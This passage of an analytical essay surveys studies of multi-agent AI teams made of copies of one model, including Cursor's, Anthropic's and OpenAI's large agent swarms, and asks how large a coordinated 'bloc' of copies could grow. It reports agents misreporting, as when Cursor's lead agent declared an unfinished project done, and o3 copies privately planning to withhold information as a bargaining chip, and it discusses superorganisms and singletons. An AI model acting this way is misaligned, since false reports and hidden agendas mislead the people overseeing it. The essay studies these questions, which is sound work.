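Liu and colleagues conclude that copies gather the information they need but fail to integrate it, but in the runs they classified, failing to gather information was at least as common. In 29% of those runs, at least one copy received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer, such as 619 when the correct total was 620. DeepSeek's score on combining tasks was 88% if near misses counted and 62% if only exact answers did. In 37% of the classified runs, copies answered before they had enough information. One copy in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 members.

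In 30% of the runs, copies ended up with different answers, though a run could also fail in other ways. When 100 copies computed a checksum, 86 agreed on one value and the other 14 gave 11 other values among them. A bloc would not need every member to work out the answer, since one copy could do it and tell the rest. Requiring unanimity therefore makes these teams look worse than they would be in practice.

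Without instructions, the copies often found a sensible way to communicate. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to the copy numbered 0, which is close to the best arrangement. On reshuffling tasks, however, teams with a leader did worse because the leader could not handle all the data. Liu and colleagues did not test a hierarchy that combines results in stages, as Radner's processors do. Members of large teams also reached only a small part of the group. With DeepSeek, each copy sent about three messages in a team of two and about 14 in a team of 100, far too few to exchange data with 99 others.

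### When does a team beat a single agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), and extended it in 2026 to 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most teams had three working members, all copies of one model. In independent teams, the members never communicated, and the system simply joined their results together. Central teams had an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to the others and combines their results. In decentralised teams, the members debated each other. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and debate between members. Every team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent it was compared with.

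| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team design | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

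The changes are relative, so the gain of 80.8% means success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%.

A financial question is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another studies company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. The *Minecraft* tasks are mostly short sequences of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in place and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the third agent was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory.

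The 70% loss occurred in the independent teams, whose members did not communicate, so communication did not cause it. No agent in these teams compared the members' results or corrected their mistakes. Teams that did communicate lost between 39% and 50% on the same tasks.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because a high score leaves less room to improve. An agent that succeeds 63% of the time can raise its success rate by at most 59%, to 100%, while one that succeeds 35% of the time could nearly triple its rate. On the office tasks, however, the best team design helped a little despite the single agent's high score.

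The statistical evidence for this threshold is weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 results, and the tendency for teams to help less where single agents do well looked unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.004). But the results come from only six sets of tasks, and when they allowed for this, *p* rose to 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard. A different finding remained significant, that teams do well on the tasks where a single agent does well. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) also notes that the threshold result is not significant after the correction, and that Kim and colleagues offer the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle.

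Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, in a side experiment on web research. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They suggest a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, because the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. But this ceiling depends on the fixed budget. Trials in the main experiments used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, which would give each member of a team of nine little more than 500. The results show how best to divide a small amount of computing, whereas a group that added copies would normally add computers too.

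### Is it teamwork or just more attempts?

Even when a team beats a single agent, teamwork may not be the reason. Five copies produce five answers, so a fair comparison should also give the single agent five attempts and count its most common answer. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported the result of several attempts. In 53 of them, the team did no better than the several attempts. In one of the nine studies, models answered 67.0% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Five copies that debated reached 71.5%, but a vote among five copies that never communicated reached 74.7%.

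Debate adds so little in such tests because copies with the same question and the same evidence cannot give each other new information about the answer. A message can still prompt a copy to think again, but a second attempt can do that too.

Copies that each hold different evidence have something to tell each other, but they may not use it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each copy of an open-weight model part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question with four answers. After a debate, the copies did worse than random guessing, and worse than in a control condition where the content of the messages did not match the question. As in Liu and colleagues' data, having the necessary facts spread across the team was not enough.

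Voting has a limit of its own when the voters are alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how many independent voters a team is worth, and fits this to 44 arrangements of agents, including debates and teams that only vote. For ordinary models on tasks with a fixed set of answers, the effective size of a team of *N* is roughly

*N* / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)),

where *c* reflects how similar the members' answers are. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with similarity in the place of sequential work. If *c* is 0.25, five copies are worth 2.5 independent voters, 30 are worth 3.6, and no number of copies is ever worth more than four. The formula, fitted to teams of up to five, also predicted results for teams of 30. Adding different models helps more than adding copies, but a bloc made up of one model would have to give its copies different evidence instead. The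 limit applies only when copies answer the same question, and not when they divide up a job.

### Do copies of one model help each other?

So far we have assumed that copies want the same thing. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested something close to this assumption in a game where copies lose nothing by helping. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of one model and gave each copy two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. A public list showed who had which piece. Copies could request as many pieces as they liked, and a copy that sent a piece also kept it. The researchers instructed the copies to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

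The best policy is for each agent to request everything it needs, send whatever others request and submit each task once it is complete. A simple program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Most models completed far fewer. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues also ran versions of the game in which the system automatically either made all the requests or answered them all. The table gives scores for five of the eight models as a percentage of the program's score.

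| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could play the game well when the system answered its requests, but its copies did not reliably send each other information. In their private notes, 39% of entries included plans to withhold information or bargain with it, and in one entry a copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was bad at making them.

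Yadav and colleagues class o3-mini as a model that fails to cooperate, because it did badly when requests were automatic, but it truthfully answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. Automatic requests go to everyone who holds a missing piece, in every round, so o3-mini may have done badly because it couldn't handle the number of requests, rather than because it was uncooperative. The study's title is also stronger than its data justify, since they show no clear relationship between capability and cooperation across the eight models.

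Small changes to the game had large effects. Paying copies a bonus of a tenth of one task's revenue for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output, bringing it to about half of the program's. Spelling out the best policy in three short steps raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

The instructions mentioned only the group's revenue, but the game also recorded each copy's own revenue and showed it to the others. Some copies apparently treated their own revenue as the goal, so they had different goals despite having the same weights. Losses caused by differing goals are incentive costs. In other experiments, poor team results attributed to coordination may also be partly due to incentive costs, unless the researchers have checked what the copies were trying to do.

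### Can messages make a team worse?

Messages take time even when every member is helpful. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) put teams of three and six copies into a survival game in which they collected materials from wood to diamonds. Collecting valuable materials requires tools made from simpler ones, and sometimes requires several agents to work together. The clock kept running while the agents thought or wrote to each other. Some teams exchanged no messages, some had a leader who directed the others, and some discussed their plans in a fixed order before acting. The table shows their average scores.

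| Team | No messages | Leader | Discussion in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 6 copies of GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 3 copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 6 copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |

Having a leader reduced the score of three copies of GPT-5.4 by two thirds. With messages, agents less often tried to collect a material without the necessary tools, but the team had time for only 68 steps, compared with 100 for the team without messages. It also scored half as much per step, perhaps because it had less time to reach the valuable materials. But a leader helped a team of six copies of the weaker GPT-5.4-mini and a team of six copies of Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

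Each average comes from only five runs, and scores varied widely between them. The difference between three and six copies of GPT-5.4 without messages could easily be due to chance. The rules also disadvantaged larger teams, because the game advanced only when every agent had a plan. Six copies that sent no messages therefore completed 68 steps instead of 100, although they scored more per step than three did. In ordinary work, copies would seldom all have to wait while one of them was planning. The results are more relevant to jobs with a deadline, where each message has to save more time than it takes.

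### Do newer models make better teams?

Newer models have surpassed those used in all five main studies, and the evidence on the newer ones is mixed. Better models may communicate more skilfully, but they also leave less for a team to improve. Kim and colleagues checked their findings on three models newer than those in their main experiments, using the web research tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% of the time in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2 did best alone and gained least from a team, which fits the idea that stronger agents benefit less from teamwork. However, the fitted equation predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models, and they were not the best for any of them.

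*Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of training agents with rewards for the whole group, likewise reports that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. It also finds that code output grows more slowly than the size of an organisation of agents, while the number of public messages grows faster than its size. Gunther's formula would predict both results.

Most of the agents in the earlier studies had no such training for teamwork, and their instructions were often poor. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same prompts. If three short steps of advice can double the output of GPT-5-mini, better prompts might also improve other teams greatly.

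The tasks were also short, so any fixed time spent organising would take up a large share of the total. Suppose three copies need ten minutes to agree on a plan and can then divide the work evenly. They finish a half-hour job in 20 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5, and a 24-hour job in eight hours and ten minutes, a speed-up of 2.9. However, long jobs may bring new problems, because the copies' contexts have more time to diverge and their changes have more chances to conflict.

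According to *Avalon-M1*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 compares teams of one to a hundred agents on longer tasks, lasting 24 hours, and finds that scores rise with team size, with diminishing returns. The best size of seven agents found with Gemini 2.0 Flash is therefore clearly not a general limit on teams of copies. If a team's score followed Gunther's formula with a small *s*, a peak at seven agents would imply that *k* is about 0.02, while a peak at 100 or more would imply that *k* is at most 0.0001, which is at least 200 times smaller. The two tests differ in their tasks and budgets as well as their models, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to better teamwork.

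## What have teams of hundreds or thousands of agents achieved?

AI companies run the largest teams of agents and supply most of the information about them. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and two later articles describe experiments at Cursor, which sells AI coding tools and so gains if customers believe that large teams work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers teams of up to 80 agents, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) covers a team of about 10,000. Researchers had already connected more than a thousand agents in *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), but the newer teams took on work that would take people months or years.

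| Project | Agents | Time | Tokens or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: web browser | Hundreds at once | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Over a million lines of code, mostly working |
| Cursor: SQLite database | Not published | Four hours to the main comparison | $1,339 to $10,565 per run | 73–85% of tests passed in four hours, all of them later |
| Anthropic: software flaws | 45 | Not published | 27 million tokens | 266 flaws found |
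| Anthropic: fantasy game | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | Not published | Poor games |
| OpenAI: Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not published | Problem solved |
| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 in the successful group | 88 hours | 130 billion output tokens | Problem solved |

### Cursor's browser and database

Cursor first gave all its agents equal rank. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent write to the file at a time, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected any update from an agent that had not seen the latest version. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and none took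 responsibility for the hard parts of the project, which looks like shirking even though they had nothing to gain by it.

Later designs separated planning from the work. In one, a single lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It began to pause at random, refused to hand out more than a few tasks, and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin concludes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this agent had too many roles, a problem that resembles the limited attention Williamson described at the top of a firm. In the final design, a root planner divides the project among subplanners, which can subdivide their parts, and workers carry out single tasks. The workers do not communicate with one another or know the overall plan. When a worker finishes, it sends one report, including any doubts and discoveries, to the planner that requested the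 work.

Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked and merged every change, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor stopped requiring every change to be free of errors because one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and spoiled each other's repairs. Once it tolerated a small, steady number of errors, the agents saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour at their peak.

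Some of the remaining delay came from a slow disk rather than from communication. Hundreds of agents were compiling a large program on one machine, and its disk could not read and write data fast enough for all of them. In a later run, the program was split into many self-contained packages, and the agents spent far less time waiting and worked several times as fast.

Lin reports that the number of tokens the system produced grew in proportion to its size. But Cursor's next experiment showed that activity is a poor measure of progress. In July 2026, Cursor gave its old and new systems the same task, models and time, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Cursor graded the results with tests that the agents did not know about. After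 four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%.

With xAI's Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 sets of changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways, before Cursor stopped it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents had worked on one file, which accounted for 7,771 conflicts. Planners that did not know about each other had also built the same component more than once, and the program ended up with three separate packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries.

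Cursor made several changes to prevent this. Planners now settle design questions themselves and make sure that no two branches of the hierarchy decide the same one. They record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers to the document. When two workers' changes conflict, a third agent merges them. Agents can flag a file that has grown too large, and another agent splits it. The agents also write a guide that goes into every new agent's context, with a length limit so that it doesn't add too much reading.

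Because the models and the time were the same, this is good evidence that better organisation can greatly reduce coordination costs. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one only 9,908. Cursor made many changes at once, so the effect of each is unclear, and it did not vary the number of agents. It also ran two models alone but graded them only informally, so the experiment does not show that the job needed a team.

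The costs also suggest that a bloc would have reason not to make all its members identical. A team of only GPT-5.5 agents cost $10,565, while a team with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as workers cost $1,339 and produced work of similar quality. Once a planner had written clear instructions, most of the work did not need the best model. Garicano's kind of hierarchy makes sense under these conditions.

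### Anthropic's searchers and game builders

Anthropic compared a team of 45 agents to agents that worked independently. The agents on the team shared a forum and had identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21.

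The team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, so the team found about three times as many flaws per token. But Anthropic had assigned the independent agents to the core code of each project, and about half of the team's findings were outside that code. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods roughly comparable per token. Much of the team's apparent advantage may therefore have come from being free to choose where to look, and independent agents could have been given the same freedom.

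Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the team missed nine that the independent agents found. Some team members built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future. The team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate.

In this search, one agent's failure to notice a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. Building a program together is harder because the parts depend on each other. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams were told only to organise themselves and cooperate, others were divided into set groups such as programmers and play testers, and others had a "CEO" that assigned all the work. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at a speed suited to people, and their controls were baffling.

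The model made a much bigger difference to how the teams worked. As teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes was merged into the shared program, and this share fell steeply with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Teams using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files and so had few conflicts with the others. Only teams using Sonnet 5 merged a large share of their changes while also doing substantial work on the same files.

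Structure mattered a lot at Cursor but little in Anthropic's comparison, probably in part because Anthropic compared three sets of instructions, whereas Cursor spent months adjusting both its instructions and the software its agents worked through. Telling agents that one of them is in charge does not give that agent a good way to divide up a program.

Some failures came from the agents' similarity, as in the problem of identical processors choosing a leader. When 30 agents started at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the program the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic told each member of a team to create something impressive. More than half wrote a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light. Adding more copies of this kind increases the number of attempts faster than the number of ideas. Agents with similar projects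 also ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

Anthropic also tested whether groups of four agents could combine what each member knew. The facts all four had pointed to the wrong choice, and the facts needed to correct it were split among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

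### How did 10,000 agents work on one proof?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. Agents running on an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking it in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

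OpenAI had started by assigning its agents all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups of different sizes and let them communicate only within their own group, so the groups could not learn from one another. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

After a group of nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. OpenAI also moved the agents to a better-trained version of the model while they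 were working.

The agents seem to have worked mostly alone, even within their groups. While working on Navier–Stokes, they wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout and sent all of these messages, each would have sent about three an hour. An agent that reads a million tokens an hour would need 15 years to read everything they wrote. No agent could have followed all of the work, so the group must have relied heavily on selecting what to pass on.

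OpenAI did not describe how the 10,000 agents divided their work or how many of them contributed to the final argument. They may have built different parts of one proof, or most may have explored routes that led nowhere while a few made progress. People also did some of the coordinating. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who decided, among other things, when to abandon the other problems. The result shows that a very large group can be useful on one problem, but not that 10,000 copies can act as one without human direction.

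The price was low for such a result. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes.

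A dispute about credit also affects how much of the result we can attribute to the size of the group, because the agents had less searching to do if an outside idea helped them. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved a different version of the Euler problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Euler solution used a totally different method, but its Navier–Stokes proof used one similar to theirs. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

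### Do more agents add ability or only speed?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly makes a team faster. He writes that gains in the ability to solve harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam is responding to studies of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. These studies assume that huge numbers of agents would make research much more productive. He compares their assumptions with curves from experiments, scaling each curve by its gain from one to ten agents. The gap is already large at 100 agents and would reach several orders of magnitude at a billion if the curves continued the same way.

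One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about teams, because the extra tokens may have gone into longer work by single agents, and the number of experiments may have depended on how many computers were free to run them. It is also risky to extend a curve to a billion agents from experiments with so few.

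Naam doesn't think the matter is settled. He says he has less experimental data than he would like, and that better methods for dividing problems among agents could change the outlook, though the structure of machine-learning research may prevent this. He treats newly released Anthropic data as a natural experiment that could change his mind. He thinks the harder question is whether teams can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement might need.

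The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion about speed, but was less pessimistic about size. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports his finding that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well, but could in theory finish in half the time. In Ord's analysis, having ten times as many agents has the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If this pattern held, 10,000 agents would perform as well as one agent with 81 to 625 times as many tokens. Most of the computing would be wasted, but the team's performance would keep rising. In Gunther's formula, by contrast, a team that is too large does worse than a smaller one.

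Ord said he had hoped for lower returns, because they would have made a runaway increase in AI capability less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that the returns could be even greater once agents learn to coordinate productively.

Speed and ability are also hard to separate when a problem is very large. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did as much work as one copy would do in about 100 years. For practical purposes, a group that can get a result in four days has an ability that a single copy lacks, even if the copy would eventually get the same result.

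A single agent might also never finish. Cursor's single agents lost track of the browser project and declared success too early. Lin suspects that dividing the work between planners and workers helps mainly because neither has to hold both the overall goal and all the details in its context, and that working in parallel matters less. If he is right, a team can do things that one agent could not do in any amount of time, at least until models handle long contexts better. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI has tested this by publishing a comparison between a team and one agent given as many tokens as the whole team.

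### Can models learn to work in teams?

Naam's curves describe current agents, but Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that agents will change. At the time, developers usually specified each agent's role and even how many agents to start. Anthropic's research system, for example, had one agent for searching and another for citations. Epoch AI compared such instructions to telling a model to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained models to do so. Developers could similarly train models to decide how many agents to start, how to divide a task, and what to do when two agents conflict.

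Epoch AI based its optimism partly on that research system, which beat a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal test. The system also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so much of the gain may have come from more computing. Epoch AI acknowledged that the extra cost would not always be worthwhile, and that large gains require tasks whose parts need little shared context. It believed that most economically relevant tasks meet this condition but called the true share an open problem.

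Later evidence supports parts of this forecast. Sonnet 5 worked on shared files much more successfully than earlier models, and Mythos 5 was far better at pooling scattered facts. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to design organisations for agents much as they design companies, but now thinks organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". Lin likewise noted that the models in Cursor's planner-and-worker system had no explicit training for it.

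However, Cursor's old and new systems used the same models and got very different results, so human design still mattered a great deal in July 2026. Anthropic also warned that making each agent more intelligent doesn't naturally lead to coordination. This fits Epoch AI's view that developers will have to train agents directly to coordinate. Training can reduce bad messages and duplicated tasks, but it cannot shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order.

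### Which tasks reward more agents?

Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates the effect of such chains. He represents a task as a graph of steps, each of which can start only when all the steps it builds on are finished. Whenever an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step elsewhere in the graph. Chai fitted the graphs to two real searches for better ways to train AI models, one for a language model and one for an image generator. In these searches, each step tries a change to an earlier training recipe, and some steps combine several changes.

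A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers. A step in the first layer takes one unit of time, and the time rises evenly to ten units in the deepest layer. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units for all the steps. Even the largest team would need about 94, because it has to work through at least one chain from top to bottom, one step at a time, so no team could be much more than 30 times as fast as one agent. Amdahl's law sets the same kind of limit, but this one comes from the shape of the task.

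Chai measures success by how many steps the agents finish and how good the best finished recipe is. Extra agents can quickly cover many steps near the top of the graph, where about five in six changes are improvements, compared with about one in three in the deepest layer. In the two real searches, the best recipe was 94% and 92% of the way down, so a team of any size would have had to go through most of a chain to reach it. If much AI research has this structure, Naam has good reason to doubt that a billion agents would speed it up enormously.

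Agents can also make separate attempts. In Chai's model, each attempt explores its own graph. A typical graph's best recipe scores 0.83 on his scale, but about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95. Ten agents that each explored a different graph to the end would have an 84% chance of finding at least one such recipe, though they would take as long as a single agent. OpenAI's separate groups had a similar advantage if they tried different approaches. Anthropic's many compilers and ray tracers suggest that copies of one model may need outside help to try different approaches.

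The projects that went well also produced work that could be checked easily without relying on its author. Lean can verify a proof, a compiler rejects code that does not fit together, and a second agent can confirm a software flaw. A thousand failed attempts then do little harm, because the group can discard them and keep the one that works. Agents have no comparable way to check whether a game is enjoyable. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams that combined results without checking them did especially badly on tasks with dependent steps.

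Agents have less need to talk when their work is easy to check, but talking still helps with some kinds of work. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the paper *SwarmWorld* by Pal, Wang and Buehler, quotes their finding that interaction helped agents most when they had to build and maintain a body of technology together, and less when they only had to find one record-setting object. In the simulated world, the agents formed lasting clusters around particular technologies rather than all staying in step, and a few agents carried ideas between the clusters.

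## Can a bloc avoid these costs by coordinating less?

Copies can be on the same side without working together. Most of the costs described so far arise when copies combine their information or coordinate their actions, and a copy that works alone avoids them without becoming less loyal. Coordination costs may therefore limit how many copies can act as a unit at one time, but not how many can belong to the same bloc. This is probably the best argument against a maximum size, though its strength depends on how much unity a bloc needs.

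### Three levels of unity

The least demanding level is peace, in which members never attack or rob one another. Copies need only a way to recognise other members, such as a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each check involves just the two copies that meet, so it takes no more work in a bloc of a trillion than in a bloc of ten. But an outsider that steals a key can pass as a member until the bloc has warned everyone.

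Members with a common policy also deal with outsiders in the same way. For example, they might agree that if anyone attacks one of them, all of them will stop trading with the attacker. Every copy has to receive the policy, but only once. If each copy passes it on to ten others, it reaches a billion copies in nine rounds. After that, members need to communicate only to change the policy or to report an event that triggers it, such as an attack. Colonies at different stars would have to rely on this kind of loose coordination.

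Tight coordination is the most demanding level. Members keep adjusting to one another, so they face all the limits on reading messages, combining reports and communicating over a distance.

A bloc can coordinate more closely in some places than in others. The copies in one hospital could coordinate tightly, all the bloc's hospitals could follow a common policy, and the copies in hospitals could just be at peace with those in shipyards.

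### Why can systems made of separate parts grow large?

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that large systems usually consist of parts within parts because such systems are much easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. If the phone rings while Tempus is working, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so an interruption costs him only a few minutes' work. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part, Tempus has to place about 2.3 million parts on average to finish one watch, and Hora about 1,200. Tempus is therefore about 2,000 times as slow. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.)

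Simon tentatively applied this to empires. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the major units it had been built from, and did not "crumble to dust". Similarly, a bloc whose divisions can run themselves could lose its head office or several divisions and keep the rest.

Such divisions also need less communication. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer in each is enough to track later changes. In general, each part behaves almost independently in the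 short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only in aggregate.

Copies in a nearly decomposable bloc would exchange details within their own team and only totals or averages with other teams. Suppose a million copies form teams of 100, with 100 teams in each region and 100 regions in the bloc. Linking every pair of copies within a team, every pair of teams within a region, and every pair of regions takes about 50 million links, or 50 per copy, compared with 500 billion if every copy were linked to every other. With one more level of grouping, a bloc of 100 million copies would still need only about 50 links per copy.

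However, the bloc's work has to suit this structure. Simon noted that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but are very few among all conceivable systems. Economies mostly qualify, because the price of a good depends mainly on a few other goods. Consumers are an exception because they buy from most industries. A shared supply of electricity and computing time would connect a bloc's divisions in the same way, though internal prices could handle much of the coordination this requires.

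Near-decomposability also makes a large system slow to act as a whole. An outsider who negotiated with the bloc for a year might find it perfectly consistent, because its divisions would have had time to confer. If the outsider needed an answer within an hour, they would be dealing with a single division.

### Would copies form one large group or many?

Shulman expected superorganisms to spread because they would outcompete other groups in the market. If anyone can copy workers cheaply, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the computers, and even a modestly more productive group can outbid the others for hardware. Shulman thought superorganisms would have large advantages. They could save a copy at its most alert, run it for an hour, delete it and start again from the saved state, which he thought might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. They could also try different teaching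 methods on millions of copies and keep only those that learned best.

Shulman's route from several superorganisms to a singleton relies more on common policies than on tight coordination. Suppose two states that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology. Each sends copies into the other's territory to serve as inspectors on joint teams. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, so they cannot hide codes in them, and their operators regularly reset them to a saved state, so they do not carry secrets home. Shulman suggested that extending such arrangements to many superorganisms could unite the world. This would require a great deal of inspection, but the inspectors would not have to share most of what they saw.

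Bostrom considers the same question in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), asking whether a world that still had several powers after advanced AI arrived might later become a singleton. He discusses two routes. Superorganisms could make it efficient for organisations to be much larger, or the powers could unite by treaty.

Hanson also expected large groups of copies, but he expected many of them to compete. In *The Age of Em*, all the copies of one original human form a clan. Members of a clan trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, and they share finances, legal liability and politics. The thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. Hanson expected shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs.

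These clans could be enormous. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) reports Hanson's observation that the typical community in each era has been roughly the square of the size in the era before. Farmers lived in villages of about a thousand people, and most people today live in urban areas of about a million, so ems might live in communities of about a trillion. If a thousand clans shared such a community equally, each would have a billion members. A pattern with so few eras is weak support for a forecast, but it shows that Hanson had doubts about a single world-sized group even though he considered very large groups possible.

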